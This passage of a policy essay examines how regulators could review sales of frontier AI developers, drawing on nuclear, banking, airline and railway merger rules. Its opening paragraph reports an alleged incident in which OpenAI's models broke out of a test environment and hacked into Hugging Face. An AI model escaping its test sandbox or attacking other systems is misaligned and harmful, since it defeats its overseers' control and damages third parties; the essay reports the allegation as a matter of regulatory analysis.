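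A little over a year later, on 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The reported claims rest on public nuisance and on California's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state did not need the conditions of 2025 to bring them. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. Even so, the attack happened during testing, after two attorneys general had spent a year on OpenAI's safety structure, so approving an owner or a structure does not replace supervising the daily work.

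The example also has a narrow legal basis. The attorneys general could act because a charity controlled OpenAI, and they would have no such power over the sale of a developer that is not controlled by a charity.

### What AI licensing proposals leave out

The best-known proposals for AI licences contain little about rules on new owners, although a licensing law would be the obvious place for them, as it is for nuclear reactors.

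ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud companies and data centres would need another if their capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ operations per second. A third would cover applications built on a licensed model. The brief has no rule on the transfer of a licence or a change in the licensee's ownership. A company that bought a large data centre and ran it itself would presumably need the second licence. If it bought the data centre's parent company instead, the licensee would stay the same and the regulator might have nothing to decide. The nuclear rule covers this kind of purchase because it applies to licences transferred "indirectly" as well as directly.

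The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would base permits on independent private audits, and proposes hardware monitoring and emergency powers. The center's outline of its key policies does not mention the approval of new owners. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggested licences for computing clusters, training and deployment, with conditions including security and testing, but he did not discuss the sale of a licensee.

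These authors may have assumed that a licence would bind whoever took over the business. None of them argues for a safety-only review of acquisitions, so the case for one in AI has to draw on the other industries and the few AI transactions that officials have examined.

### Criteria for an AI review

Four criteria follow from the harms that a later penalty cannot reverse.

The first is the security of the weights during the handover. Before any copy leaves the seller's systems, the regulator would inspect where the buyer plans to keep it. Smith's suggested licence terms could serve as a checklist: limits on who can access the model, a programme against insider threats, and protection built into the hardware. Both companies would also have to account for every copy made during the move. New York's law helps only partly, because a sale is an authorised transfer and the law requires large developers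 to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Nuclear law offers a way to cover the sale of a copy of a model's weights. The eCFR's *Inalienability of licenses* applies the consent rule to licences for source material, mainly natural uranium and thorium. Another rule requires a licensee, before transferring such material, to check that the recipient's licence covers that type and quantity. An AI law could likewise forbid a developer to send frontier weights to anyone not approved to hold them. This would cover buyers that do no training, whom the training-based definitions in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act may miss.

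The second criterion is whether enough safety and security staff will remain. The regulator cannot force people to work for a new owner, so a law would have to protect the work these teams do instead of trying to keep particular people. The buyer could name the people who will lead security and model testing, state how many staff each team needs, and show how it will replace those who leave. As in a reactor transfer, the regulator would examine the plans more closely when the buyer intends a bigger reorganisation. The regulator could also require a report as soon as a team falls below an agreed size, since an annual report would have come too late at Twitter.

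Third, the buyer should keep the seller's safety commitments, which New York's law would let it rewrite. A regulator with approval powers could require the buyer to follow the seller's safety framework for, say, two years and to get the regulator's consent before weakening it. Similarly, the OpenAI conditions bar the nonprofit from materially changing the safety committee's authority without telling California in advance.

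The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows why such promises need legal force. The company, which offers chatbots that play characters, is far from the frontier, but its sale raised the same problem. It had voluntarily restricted what minors could do with its chatbots. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a future buyer could reverse these measures, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general objected in court to the terms of the auction. Those terms would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policies and pass users' chats to another owner without telling the states or the court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

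The company announced a winner on 2 December, subject to a judge's approval. The buyer would not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It is not certain that the states' objection caused this change, but the change came within ten days of their filing and before the sale was final.

The fourth criterion is the buyer's record. The winning bidder for Character.AI, Smirks and Pangs, was a new company backed by a venture fund, so it had no record to examine. Bank supervisors in such cases examine the people who will run the business and the investors behind the purchase, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would also have to decide how to treat unproven accusations. If OpenAI tried to buy a rival while California's case was pending, a regulator that could count only court findings would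 have to ignore the lawsuit, but if allegations counted too, a prosecutor could damage a company's chances by suing it. The regulator could avoid both problems by examining the incident and asking what the buyer has changed since.

A buyer with weak safety practices may still be safer than the present owner if the owner is running out of money. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. A frontier laboratory in that position might be unable to pay its security staff, and if the regulator refused the only bidder, the model weights would stay with a company that could no longer protect them. The law could let the regulator approve such a buyer under strict conditions, or order the seller to keep the weights in secure storage until a better buyer appeared.

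### Whether fitness is too vague

Critics can object that a "fitness" test would hardly limit the regulator. Nobody has settled how well a developer must guard its model weights or how many safety researchers it needs, so an official who disliked a buyer could always find something wrong with the buyer.

Bank supervision in Italy gives some support to this fear. In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and a smaller Italian rival competed to buy Banca Antonveneta. EU law at the time let supervisors oppose a buyer under a broad test of sound and prudent management. The governor of the Bank of Italy, Antonio Fazio, favoured the Italian bidder, and resigned that December after the affair became a scandal. In 2007 the EU replaced the broad test with the present list of grounds, the deadline and the ban on considering the market's economic needs.

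California's agreement with OpenAI is a milder example. Its first term commits the nonprofit and the company to having their headquarters in California, as long as this is compatible with the mission and the directors' duties. This may be good for the state's economy, but it has no obvious benefit for the safety of a model. Bonta was supervising a charity under broad powers that were not limited to safety. A safety-only statute could rule out such a condition by allowing only conditions that address one of the listed grounds.

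The statute could borrow other limits from bank supervision. The regulator would have to give written reasons, which the buyer could challenge in court. It should also publish its security standard before it reviews any deal, so that buyers can prepare and judges can test a refusal against the standard. With these limits, a regulator could still be too strict about a buyer's security or too suspicious of its record, but it would have much more difficulty refusing a buyer for being foreign, unpopular or a competitor of a favoured company.

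A narrow fitness test limits only the regulator that applies it, so a government may still use another power against a deal the regulator has approved. The European Central Bank cleared UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM in March 2025, but the Italian government then imposed conditions under its national-security powers, and UniCredit withdrew in July.

The hardest of these limits to apply to AI is the rule that silence means approval. The rule protects buyers from a supervisor that fails to act, and it works for banks because the supervisor can still intervene after the purchase. If an understaffed AI regulator missed its deadline, the weights would be transferred and the regulator could not undo it. The law could instead treat the shares and the weights separately. When the deadline passed, the buyer could complete the purchase of the company, but the weights would have to stay on the seller's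 existing systems, under the existing security team, until the regulator had inspected the systems they would move to. A buyer who wanted only a copy of the weights would then face a delay with no time limit, so that buyer would need the right to ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

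## The case for letting the safety regulator judge competition too

A safety-only review excludes a deal's competitive effects. Under a public-interest test, the regulator would weigh those effects too, either in place of the competition authority or alongside it. People who favour this approach in other industries give three reasons.

- A specialist regulator knows its industry best. One that inspects frontier developers all year should know which models customers treat as substitutes and how long a new laboratory would need to catch up.
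- General enforcers choose their cases. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission cover nearly the whole economy, and nothing obliges them to look hard at a particular deal.
- Market structure may itself cause danger. If the number of developers affects how carefully they work, a regulator that must ignore that number is ignoring part of its own subject.

These reasons do not all support the same law. A safety regulator can share its expertise with the competition authority without deciding anything itself. Concern about enforcers' discretion is a reason to give some body a duty to review, but any body could have that duty. Only the point about market structure supports having a safety regulator decide.

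### The brief to the nuclear regulator

The fullest statement of the first two reasons comes from nuclear power. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked whether it should stop examining competition when a reactor licence changed hands. The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that promotes competition, argued in its *Amicus Brief to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Regarding Its Antitrust Responsibilities* that the commission should continue.

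The brief starts from the Atomic Energy Act, which required the Commission to check that a licensee's activities would not "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". Taxpayers had paid for nuclear technology, and Congress did not want licensing to turn a government monopoly into a private one. This reason does not apply well to frontier AI, because private investors have paid for most of it.

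The argument from expertise applies better to AI. The Commission had attached competition conditions to many reactor licences. Some required a large utility to sell power to smaller neighbours or carry their electricity over its transmission lines. A licence transfer or merger could make such a condition worthless. For example, the utility might transfer the licence to an affiliate to escape the condition, or two utilities might merge and run their networks as one while the small neighbour's rights still covered only the old network. The institute argued that "no agency has a closer relationship" to these matters than the one that issues the licence. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it had ordered a developer to give smaller firms access to a model and the developer then merged with a company that had a better one.

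The brief says that the general antitrust enforcers decide for themselves where to use scarce staff, so their review of the electricity industry "may be sporadic, at best". It also questions whether the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could take their place, because that agency had no express antitrust mandate, had shown little interest in retail competition, and had never imposed conditions like those in the reactor licences.

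The American Antitrust Institute conceded that it had "no quarrel" with a rule that made challengers show why a competition review was needed, as long as they could obtain information that only the buyer and seller held. Under such a rule, most sales would involve no competition review. In AI, a smaller laboratory that rents computing power from the buyer might have to show that the deal threatened its supply, and it would need to see some of the buyer's internal plans to do so.

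Much of the brief is an argument that only Congress could end the review, because Congress had ordered it in the existing statute. That doesn't help legislators writing a new law. The harms the brief describes are also hypothetical, and it gives no example of a harmful transfer that the general enforcers missed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) was not persuaded and thought it "sensible" to stop the reviews.

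The complaint about staff has some later support. The findings in S. 3847, a merger bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2022, say that an "explosion of filings" had overwhelmed both enforcement agencies and that strict deadlines made this worse. But the sponsors were arguing for tougher merger law, and an overloaded agency could hire more people. Even without more staff, it would hardly miss the sale of a whole frontier laboratory, though it might miss smaller deals.

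### How bank mergers work

American banking law already combines the two kinds of review, and has done so for decades.

1. The banks apply to the agency that will supervise the merged bank. This is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, the Federal Reserve for state banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for most other state banks.
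2. The agency asks the attorney general for a report on competition, normally due within 30 days.
3. The agency weighs competition together with the banks' finances and managers, the needs of the communities they serve, their record against money laundering, and the risk to financial stability. It may not approve a monopoly. It may approve a merger that would substantially lessen competition, but only if the benefit to the community clearly outweighs the harm.
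4. After approval the banks usually wait 30 days, or as few as 15 if the attorney general agrees. If the Justice Department sues in that time, the suit automatically suspends the approval unless the court orders otherwise. If nobody sues and the merger closes, it is largely safe from later challenge under merger law.

The court then judges competition afresh, without deferring to the banking agency. So the specialist regulator decides first, but the court can overrule it if it gives competition too little weight. This arrangement grew out of a dispute over a merger of two Philadelphia banks, which the Comptroller approved in the early 1960s and the Justice Department sued to block. The merged bank would have held 30% of the local market. The Supreme Court stopped the merger in 1963, and in 1966 Congress rewrote the law and added the automatic suspension.

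The agencies have mostly avoided such fights by using a common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% give an index of 2,250. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by 300, to 2,550. Under guidelines the agencies shared from 1995, they generally looked more closely at a bank merger only if it raised the index by more than 200, to above 1,800. Merging banks could calculate the figures themselves and offer to sell branches in towns where the merger would exceed the limit.

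The agreement on method broke down in September 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department withdrew from the 1995 guidelines and began applying its general merger guidelines, with an addendum for banks. The OCC and FDIC issued new policies. Davis Polk, a law firm, noted that the OCC ended its expedited review without explaining in its rule how it would analyse competition, and that the Federal Reserve had changed nothing. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC, OCC and Justice Department Update Bank Merger Guidelines* (2024), FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg stressed that the agencies coordinate with the Justice Department on competition. Even so, for a time the procedure for merging banks depended on which agency supervised them.

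Most of this lasted less than a year. The OCC (2025) rescinded its policy in May 2025 and brought back the expedited review, and in June the president signed a congressional resolution that overturned the 2024 rule. Ballotpedia's *Statement of Policy on Bank Merger Transactions rule (2025)* describes the FDIC's March proposal to return to its older policy, with more emphasis on the HHI. The FDIC's board agreed to do so in May. The banking agency still decides on mergers, and the Justice Department can still sue. But a developer negotiating a sale over many months would have reason to worry about a test whose strictness can change twice in nine months.

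### Bills for technology companies

In July 2023, U.S. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed something similar for large online platforms. Their *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* would have created a commission to license the operators of "dominant platforms" and review their acquisitions. To count as dominant, a platform needed at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States, and either an owner worth more than $550 billion or a billion users worldwide. Lower figures applied to companies not listed on a stock exchange.

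In ordinary merger cases, the government must show that a deal would harm competition. The bill would instead have required the parties to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that the deal would serve the public interest, and the commission would have had 120 days to bar it if they failed. The bill listed thirteen relevant effects, including competition, workers, privacy, innovation, price, and "national security or public safety". The commission could also have reopened old acquisitions and ordered the companies to undo them. It would not have replaced the existing enforcers. *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes its jurisdiction as concurrent with theirs.

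Under the bill, a platform's designation as dominant would last through any change of control, so a new owner could not escape the duties that come with it. This addresses a problem that also arises in AI law.

The test involves less weighing than its long list suggests. An acquisition by a dominant operator automatically fails if the target offers "overlapping, competing, or functionally equivalent" services. Suppose a frontier laboratory is running out of money and can no longer guard its model weights, and the only bidder with strong security is Google, which would almost certainly count as a dominant operator. Both companies offer chatbots, so the commission would have to refuse the deal even if it would make the public safer. The U.S. Senate text gives the commission discretion over other deals, which it may refuse if the merged company would hold more than 33% of a market, or if the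 HHI would pass 1,800 and rise by more than 100.

The bill never left committee and expired in January 2025. Of the AI proposals from 2026, Representative Jayapal's charter framework is closest to the bill, since it would forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. That is a fixed rule, however, and would not require anyone to weigh the effects of a particular sale. The FRONTIER Act would give its proposed regulator no role in acquisitions.

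### Market structure as a source of danger

Senator Michael Bennet's proposal for a digital platform commission is closer to the third reason. His office's *Digital Platform Commission Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2024) lists "competition and consumer welfare" and preventing "harmful levels of concentration of private power over critical digital infrastructure" as separate purposes of the commission, which implies that concentration can be harmful even when prices are low and service is good.

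In AI, a merger could either reduce or increase risk. In some models of racing, developers with more rivals take more risks to finish first, which suggests that a merger could make them safer. But a merger also leaves more of the world's AI in the hands of one company, so a single bad decision or theft does more damage. A regulator persuaded by either point would care more about how many developers remained after a sale than about what they charged.

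That makes the argument narrower than it first appears. Legislators could tell the regulator to consider how a sale would affect rivals' caution, while leaving prices and customer choice to the competition authority. Such a law would widen the safety-only review without turning it into a full public-interest test. The boundary would be hard to enforce because both bodies would rely largely on the same evidence about who competes with whom and how fiercely.

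### The airline mergers of the 1980s

American aviation is the main warning against trusting a specialist regulator with mergers. For decades the Civil Aeronautics Board set fares and routes and approved mergers. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and abolished the board at the end of 1984. The Justice Department was due to take over merger review, but Congress gave it to the Department of Transportation instead, because that department knew the industry. Neither department wanted this, according to *Airline Competition* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. Transportation officials feared that the board's former staff would try to regulate the airlines again, so they scattered them across the department, and from the start this broke up the expertise that Congress had chosen the department for.

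Between 1985 and 1988 the department approved 24 mergers and held a full hearing in only four. Officials relied on a theory called contestability, which they inherited from the board.

1. An airline can move aircraft to a new route quickly and cheaply, and take them away again.
2. If the only airline on a route raises its fares too far, a rival will fly in, undercut it and make a profit.
3. The airline knows this, so it keeps its fares low even when it has no actual competitor.

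This may have been a fair description in 1979. By 1985 the large airlines had frequent-flyer programmes, bonuses for travel agents who sold more of their tickets, and booking systems that tended to favour their own flights. They could also change fares within minutes, so a newcomer could expect them to match its prices before it earned anything. GAO found that the department never studied these changes together. The department also required a merger's opponents to prove that a large share of a concentrated market would lead to higher fares, whereas the courts presumed harm once the share was large enough.

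| Deal | Objection | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest and Republic, July 1986 | The Justice Department: both airlines used Minneapolis as a hub, and a newcomer would struggle to replace the lost competition | Approved it, and said that another airline could build a hub there within a reasonable time |
| Texas Air and Eastern, August 1986 | Its own officials: too few gates and landing slots for a rival on the New York shuttle routes | Rejected it, then approved it once Eastern sold gates and slots to Pan American |
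| TWA and Ozark, September 1986 | The Justice Department: both airlines had their hub in St. Louis | Approved it |
| USAir and Piedmont, October 1987 | Its own administrative judge: airlines could charge more on routes from airports they dominated | Approved it, after considering each route separately |

The Justice Department would have accepted the TWA deal if the two airlines had sold ten adjoining gates to a competitor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Opposes TWA, Ozark Merger* reported at the time. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1988) found that after the merger, TWA's share of passengers boarding in St. Louis rose from 56% to 82%, and the number of routes with two or more competing airlines fell from 64 to 36. On 67 nonstop routes, TWA's average fares were 13 to 18% higher in 1987 than a year earlier, while fares nationally rose by 5 to 6%.

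These figures do not isolate the effect of the merger. TWA pointed out that fares were unusually low in 1986 because it had handed out discount coupons after a flight attendants' strike and a hijacking. It also added first-class seats on Ozark's old routes and flew to more cities than the two airlines combined had served before the merger. But TWA's fares from Kansas City, where the merger hardly changed its position, rose by only 0 to 13%, and TWA officials admitted that fierce competition with Ozark had held fares down in 1986. Justice Department economists later studied both mergers the department had opposed. *Antitrust Analysis of Airline Mergers* (Nannes 2000), testimony by a senior department official, reports their finding that the threat of new competitors had not prevented higher fares and reduced service. The department had an interest in showing that it had been right, but GAO's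 figures for St. Louis are consistent with its account.

In the Transportation Department's defence, the law gave it six months to decide each application, and its officials told GAO that they could rule only on the issues the parties had raised. The Justice Department had supported many of the approvals. In the TWA case, the city of St. Louis, its airport authority and the administrative judge all favoured the deal, according to the Transportation Department's *Comparison of Air Fares and Services at St. Louis* (1989). GAO did not judge whether individual decisions were correct, and it noted that more airlines competed on the busiest routes in 1988 than in 1978. Nationally, however, the five largest airlines' share of traffic rose from about 57% in 1985 to 74% in 1988.

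The department's power over airline mergers expired at the end of 1988 because Congress had set that date in the 1984 law, not as a punishment. Senators were unhappy enough to vote for an earlier transfer to the Justice Department, as the Los Angeles Times' *Transportation Official Defends Airline Mergers* reported in 1987, but that bill did not become law. The department still analyses airline mergers, but it now gives its views to the Justice Department in confidence, according to the Department of Transportation's *Mergers and Acquisitions* page.

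Some of the department's staff had seen the problem. In October 1986 the head of its aviation analysis office wrote that the department did not know enough about the industry's rapid changes to judge what further concentration would do. He asked for a full hearing on Texas Air's purchase of People Express, but his superiors chose the shorter procedure. In the USAir case, the department's lawyers and analysts ran a statistical study to rebut a merger opponent and found an even stronger link between an airline's dominance and its fares. Senior officials approved the merger anyway. An AI regulator could repeat the mistake if its leaders assumed that a start-up can always train a competitive model and ignored what their staff told them about the price of chips.

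### When one regulator has two aims

The airline cases provide less evidence about another objection, that a regulator with two aims may sacrifice one to the other. In the disputed mergers, the department believed that competition would survive, so it was not knowingly giving up competition for better transport.

Banking has a clearer example. On 1 May 2023 regulators closed First Republic, a large Californian bank that depositors were abandoning, and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, already the biggest bank in the country. American law generally stops a bank with more than 10% of the nation's deposits from buying another, but it makes an exception for failing banks. The regulators accepted more concentration in return for stability, and they may well have been right. An AI regulator would be tempted to make the same trade in less urgent cases. If two leading laboratories merged, there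 would be one set of weights to guard and one company to inspect, and the regulator's officials would be blamed for a theft but not for higher prices. Conversely, a regulator anxious to keep a fourth competitor alive might overlook a buyer's poor security.

Supporters of a public-interest test can reply that separate reviews do not remove the conflict. If one body considers only safety, the other considers only competition, and either can block a sale, neither weighs a large gain in security against a small loss of competition. A single regulator must weigh the two and give written reasons that a court can examine. The American Antitrust Institute gave a more formal answer to the claim that safety was the nuclear regulator's real mission, which was that Congress had made competition part of the mission too.

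Legislators can also limit how far the regulator may trade safety against competition. They could make the security of the weights a minimum condition, so that no benefit to competition could excuse a buyer who failed it. They could also adopt the rule for bank mergers, under which the benefits must clearly outweigh the harm to competition and the Justice Department can challenge the deal in court. Court review matters most when two leading laboratories want to merge, because approving the merger would make the regulator's own work easier. But the Justice Department would have to sue before the companies combine their models and staff, so the law would also need to include the automatic suspension of the merger.

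## The case for one deciding authority that takes advice from the others

Even after a banking agency approves a bank merger, the Justice Department can sue to stop it. A law could avoid such conflicts by giving the whole decision to one authority. The other bodies would advise it, and its decision would stand unless a court overturned it.

The companies would then have one timetable and one decision. One body would have to weigh safety against competition, as under a public-interest test, and be accountable for the result.

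The deciding authority could be a specialist body for the industry, a competition authority or a government minister. Each arrangement already exists somewhere, though none was designed for AI.

### How American railways do it

The Surface Transportation Board (STB), an independent federal agency, has exclusive power over mergers of American railways. Once it approves a merger, the companies are exempt from antitrust law and any other law that would stop them carrying it out. The Justice Department can only advise. FreightWaves' *STB proposes schedule for review of UP-NS merger* reports that an early timetable for the largest pending case would give the Justice and Transportation departments 15 more days than other parties to comment. The STB may reject their advice, as it did in 1996, when it approved Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific against the Justice Department's objections.

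A separate agency, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), advises on safety, and it also writes and enforces the rules for running trains. When two large railways want to merge, they must prepare a safety integration plan, which explains how they will carry out each step of the merger safely. A joint rule of the two agencies sets out the procedure (Federal Register, 2002).

1. No later than 60 days after they apply for approval, the railways send a proposed plan to the FRA and the STB.
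2. The FRA checks whether the plan gives a "reasonable assurance of safety" and sends comments to the STB's environmental staff, who publish both in a draft environmental review.
3. The public comments on the draft. The STB then decides whether to approve the merger, and if it does, it makes compliance with the plan a condition.
4. The combined railway must follow a plan that the FRA has approved. FRA inspectors watch the integration and can penalise the railway for departing from the plan.

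The FRA also reports to the STB while the railways integrate and tells it when the FRA thinks they have finished safely, according to FindLaw's *The Safety Integration Plan process*.

### The accidents behind the plans

The agencies developed these plans after two mergers in the mid-1990s went badly. The Federal Register's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998) describes what the FRA found.

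After Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific, it cut at least 1,500 jobs while traffic was growing. It paid experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave and sent Union Pacific crews onto lines whose operating rules they had not learned. Trains backed up across Texas, and overworked crews and supervisors tried to clear them. Five employees died in accidents in the summer of 1997.

The other merger joined Burlington Northern to the Santa Fe railway. In February 1996, soon after the two combined, a freight train derailed in California's Cajon Pass, killing the conductor and the brakeman. Hazardous cargo burned, and the fire closed an interstate highway for two days. A device at the rear of the train that might have prevented the accident was not working properly. Officials in the field knew that such devices often failed on trains over the pass, but nobody had told headquarters. The FRA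 blamed the merged company's poor planning for other dangers too. Incompatible databases produced incomplete lists of what trains were carrying. The company also told crews to identify every train by the new initials and the locomotive's number, so a dispatcher could mistake two locomotives with the same number, one from each old fleet, for a single locomotive.

These accounts come from the agency that wanted the new rule, and they do not compare the merged railways with similar ones that stayed independent. But the problems are specific, and most arose directly from joining two organisations.

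The plans were first tried when Norfolk Southern and CSX divided up a third railway, Conrail. The FRA found that neither buyer had systematically set out how it would combine operations, and at the FRA's request the STB ordered both to do so. The STB approved the deal in 1998. Two years later the FRA still found trains running without the paperwork for their hazardous cargo, and the heads of both companies told the STB about safety problems they had had despite the plans. The plans did, however, give inspectors something to check the companies' work against.

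### Whether the safety adviser has a veto

The railways' trade association accepted safety plans for the largest mergers but wanted only the STB to approve the plans. It argued that FRA approval would encroach on the STB's exclusive power and might delay integration. Guilford Transportation Industries saw no need for the rule, arguing that existing safety regulations already applied and that unsafe railways lose money.

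The agencies replied that the FRA has no "veto power" over a merger. It regulates how the companies combine their operations after the STB has allowed them to merge, and it needs to approve a plan so that it has a standard to enforce. If the FRA rejects a plan, it must say what is missing, and the agencies expected any large railway to be able to fix it. The agencies also dropped a sentence from the 1998 draft because critics had read it as a veto. That sentence would have required a railway to have an approved plan before it changed its operations to carry out the merger.

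An AI law could use a similar plan. It would specify which company's safety framework applies at each stage, who guards each set of weights, and when staff from one laboratory get access to the other's models. Two laboratories with different lists of authorised users could easily make the same sort of mistake as Burlington Northern and Santa Fe made with their locomotives. The sentence that the agencies dropped would be worth restoring, though, because inspectors can correct a bad railway plan while the trains are running, but correcting an AI plan after weights have leaked would be too late.

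The claim that a safety adviser has no veto would then be harder to defend. The FRA could say that any large railway could meet its standard because railways had decades of detailed operating rules, but an AI regulator might decide that no available data centre was secure enough for a particular model. The merger could still close, but the two companies could not combine their most valuable property.

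### The Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern case

Union Pacific agreed in July 2025 to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion, which would create the first single-owner railway to span the United States. The deal is the first test of stricter rules that the STB adopted in 2001, when only seven large railways were left. Five state attorneys general who oppose the deal explain in *Union Pacific's Proposal to Buy Norfolk Southern* (Knudsen, Kobach and colleagues, 2026) that such a merger must now "enhance" competition to be in the public interest. They complain that the railways have begun to argue, in a footnote, that they need not meet this standard.

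The Surface Transportation Board (STB) unanimously rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026. The companies applied again on 30 April. In May, the board announced in *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration* (2026) that it had accepted this version but was pausing the review until the companies supplied more information.

Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern filed a new safety plan with their second application. The *Safety Integration Plan* (2026), which they prepared in consultation with the FRA, covers twelve subjects, from corporate culture and training to hazardous materials and computer systems. The companies would integrate over three years. Each would keep its own approved safety programmes until they had reviewed both sets and worked out how to combine them. An appendix gives estimated start and completion dates for each part of the work.

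The plan predicts no harm to safety, mainly because the two networks meet end to end and barely overlap. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since Burlington Northern and Santa Fe also had mostly end-to-end networks when they merged. KCUR's *Missouri could lose railroad jobs if Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern merge* (2026) quotes a track worker at the merged company who worries that another merger would leave fewer people to repair the lines. He is a local official of a union that opposes the deal.

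The review resumed on 18 August. The Surface Transportation Board's (STB) *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026) set deadlines of 18 November for comments and 16 February 2027 for replies, with a public hearing on a date still to be set. In September the STB unanimously refused to dismiss the application without a full review, as Union Pacific (2026) announced. A rival railway, Canadian Pacific Kansas City, has since asked the STB to end the review, and the merging companies have opposed that request. On 3 December the merger was still pending, according to MarketBeat's *Union Pacific Volumes Jump 10% as Merger Finances Strengthen*. The locomotive engineers' union BLET expects no final decision before late 2027. If so, the parties will have waited more than two years for a decision from a single authority that was supposed to spare them delay.

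The rival's request concerns a threat that Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, made to customers at a conference in March 2026. He said he would probably raise rates by 3 or 4% for those who had opposed the merger, "just to teach you a lesson". dpa-AFX's *Union Pacific, Norfolk Southern Say Looking Forward To STB's Continued Evaluation* (2026) reports that he later apologised and called it an attempt at humour. Any merger authority depends on customers for evidence, and customers with few alternatives may keep quiet after such a threat, whether or not it was meant. A start-up that rents its computing power from the buyer of a frontier laboratory would be in the same position. A sole decision-maker would need to take such evidence in confidence, because no second authority would be collecting it.

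### If the competition authority decides

Congress would have to create an equivalent of the STB for AI. A competition authority already exists, so legislators might prefer to let it decide and have the safety regulator advise it. However, the authority may not be able to lawfully use all of that advice.

Competition law recognises quality as well as price. If two developers compete to offer the more reliable chatbot, a merger that ends this rivalry may harm customers even if the price stays the same. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it said that privacy as such was outside merger law but could count as an aspect of quality if customers cared about it. By the same reasoning, safety would count to the extent that customers consider it when choosing between products. Parents may choose a chatbot that won't give their child dangerous advice, but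 few customers consider how well the developer guards the model's weights, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

Companies can also argue that a merger's benefits, known as efficiencies, make up for the loss of competition. Hospital mergers are the best guide to how authorities treat such claims, because better care can save lives.

In the United States, the argument rarely succeeds. St. Luke's, a hospital group in Idaho, bought the largest independent group of doctors in Nampa in 2012. The trial judge believed the deal was meant to improve patients' health and probably would, but still ordered St. Luke's to undo it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In the Philadelphia bank case of 1963, the Supreme Court had already held that wider social or economic benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. A laboratory that promised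 better security would face the same obstacle.

British law is more flexible, because the CMA may clear a merger that harms competition if it brings customers benefits that outweigh the harm, such as higher quality, and that they would be unlikely to get otherwise. In 2017 the CMA let two hospital trusts in Manchester merge on this ground. It found that the merger would reduce competition but, after taking advice from the health service's regulator, concluded that the gains in care mattered more. This is the closest precedent for a competition authority that decides with a safety regulator's help. The health regulator had a statutory duty to advise on benefits to patients. In 2022 Parliament removed mergers between hospital trusts of this kind from the CMA's control.

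In the EU, the Merger Regulation requires the Commission to consider technical and economic progress, but only if it helps consumers and does not obstruct competition. Under the Commission's 2004 merger guidelines, efficiencies had to benefit consumers, be verifiable, and be unattainable by less harmful means. In principle, the benefits had to reach customers in the markets the merger would harm. The Commission began revising these guidelines in May 2025, and one of the seven topics in its consultation covered security and other public-policy concerns. The Commission can use new guidelines to explain how it will treat evidence about security, but not to add a ground for approval that the regulation lacks.

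Under all three systems, then, a competition authority could hear a safety regulator's most important warnings and still be unable to act on them. To change that, legislators would have to add safety to the legal test, which would make it a public-interest test.

### If ministers decide

National-security screening already gives ministers the final decision on some deals. In the UK, the minister who decides under the National Security and Investment Act has worked from the Cabinet Office since 2023. The minister leaves competition to the CMA, so a large deal may go through two reviews at the same time.

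The minister's decision ranks above the CMA's. A purchase that needs advance approval is legally void if the buyer completes it without that approval, and the CMA cannot override the minister's prohibition of a deal. After a security review, the minister can also direct the CMA to take or not to take a step in its own merger case, if this is necessary and proportionate to deal with a security risk. The minister must consult the CMA first. The obvious use of this power is to stop a remedy that would create a danger, such as the sale of a division to a buyer the government distrusts. A bolder use might be to stop the CMA from breaking up a merger that had moved dangerous model weights to a safer owner.

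The act's power over assets covers licences too. The first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although the university would have kept the technology and its ownership would not have changed. A licence for a copy of model weights is a similar transaction. The act does not define national security, so a minister could probably also intervene against a British buyer whose careless security might let a hostile state steal the weights.

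In the EU, member states may not apply their own competition law to mergers that the Commission reviews. But Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets them take additional measures to protect public security, media plurality and the rules that keep banks and insurers sound. A state that wants to protect any other interest must first ask the Commission, which has 25 working days to answer. Measures must also respect the rest of EU law, so a government cannot use security as a pretext to keep out a foreign buyer.

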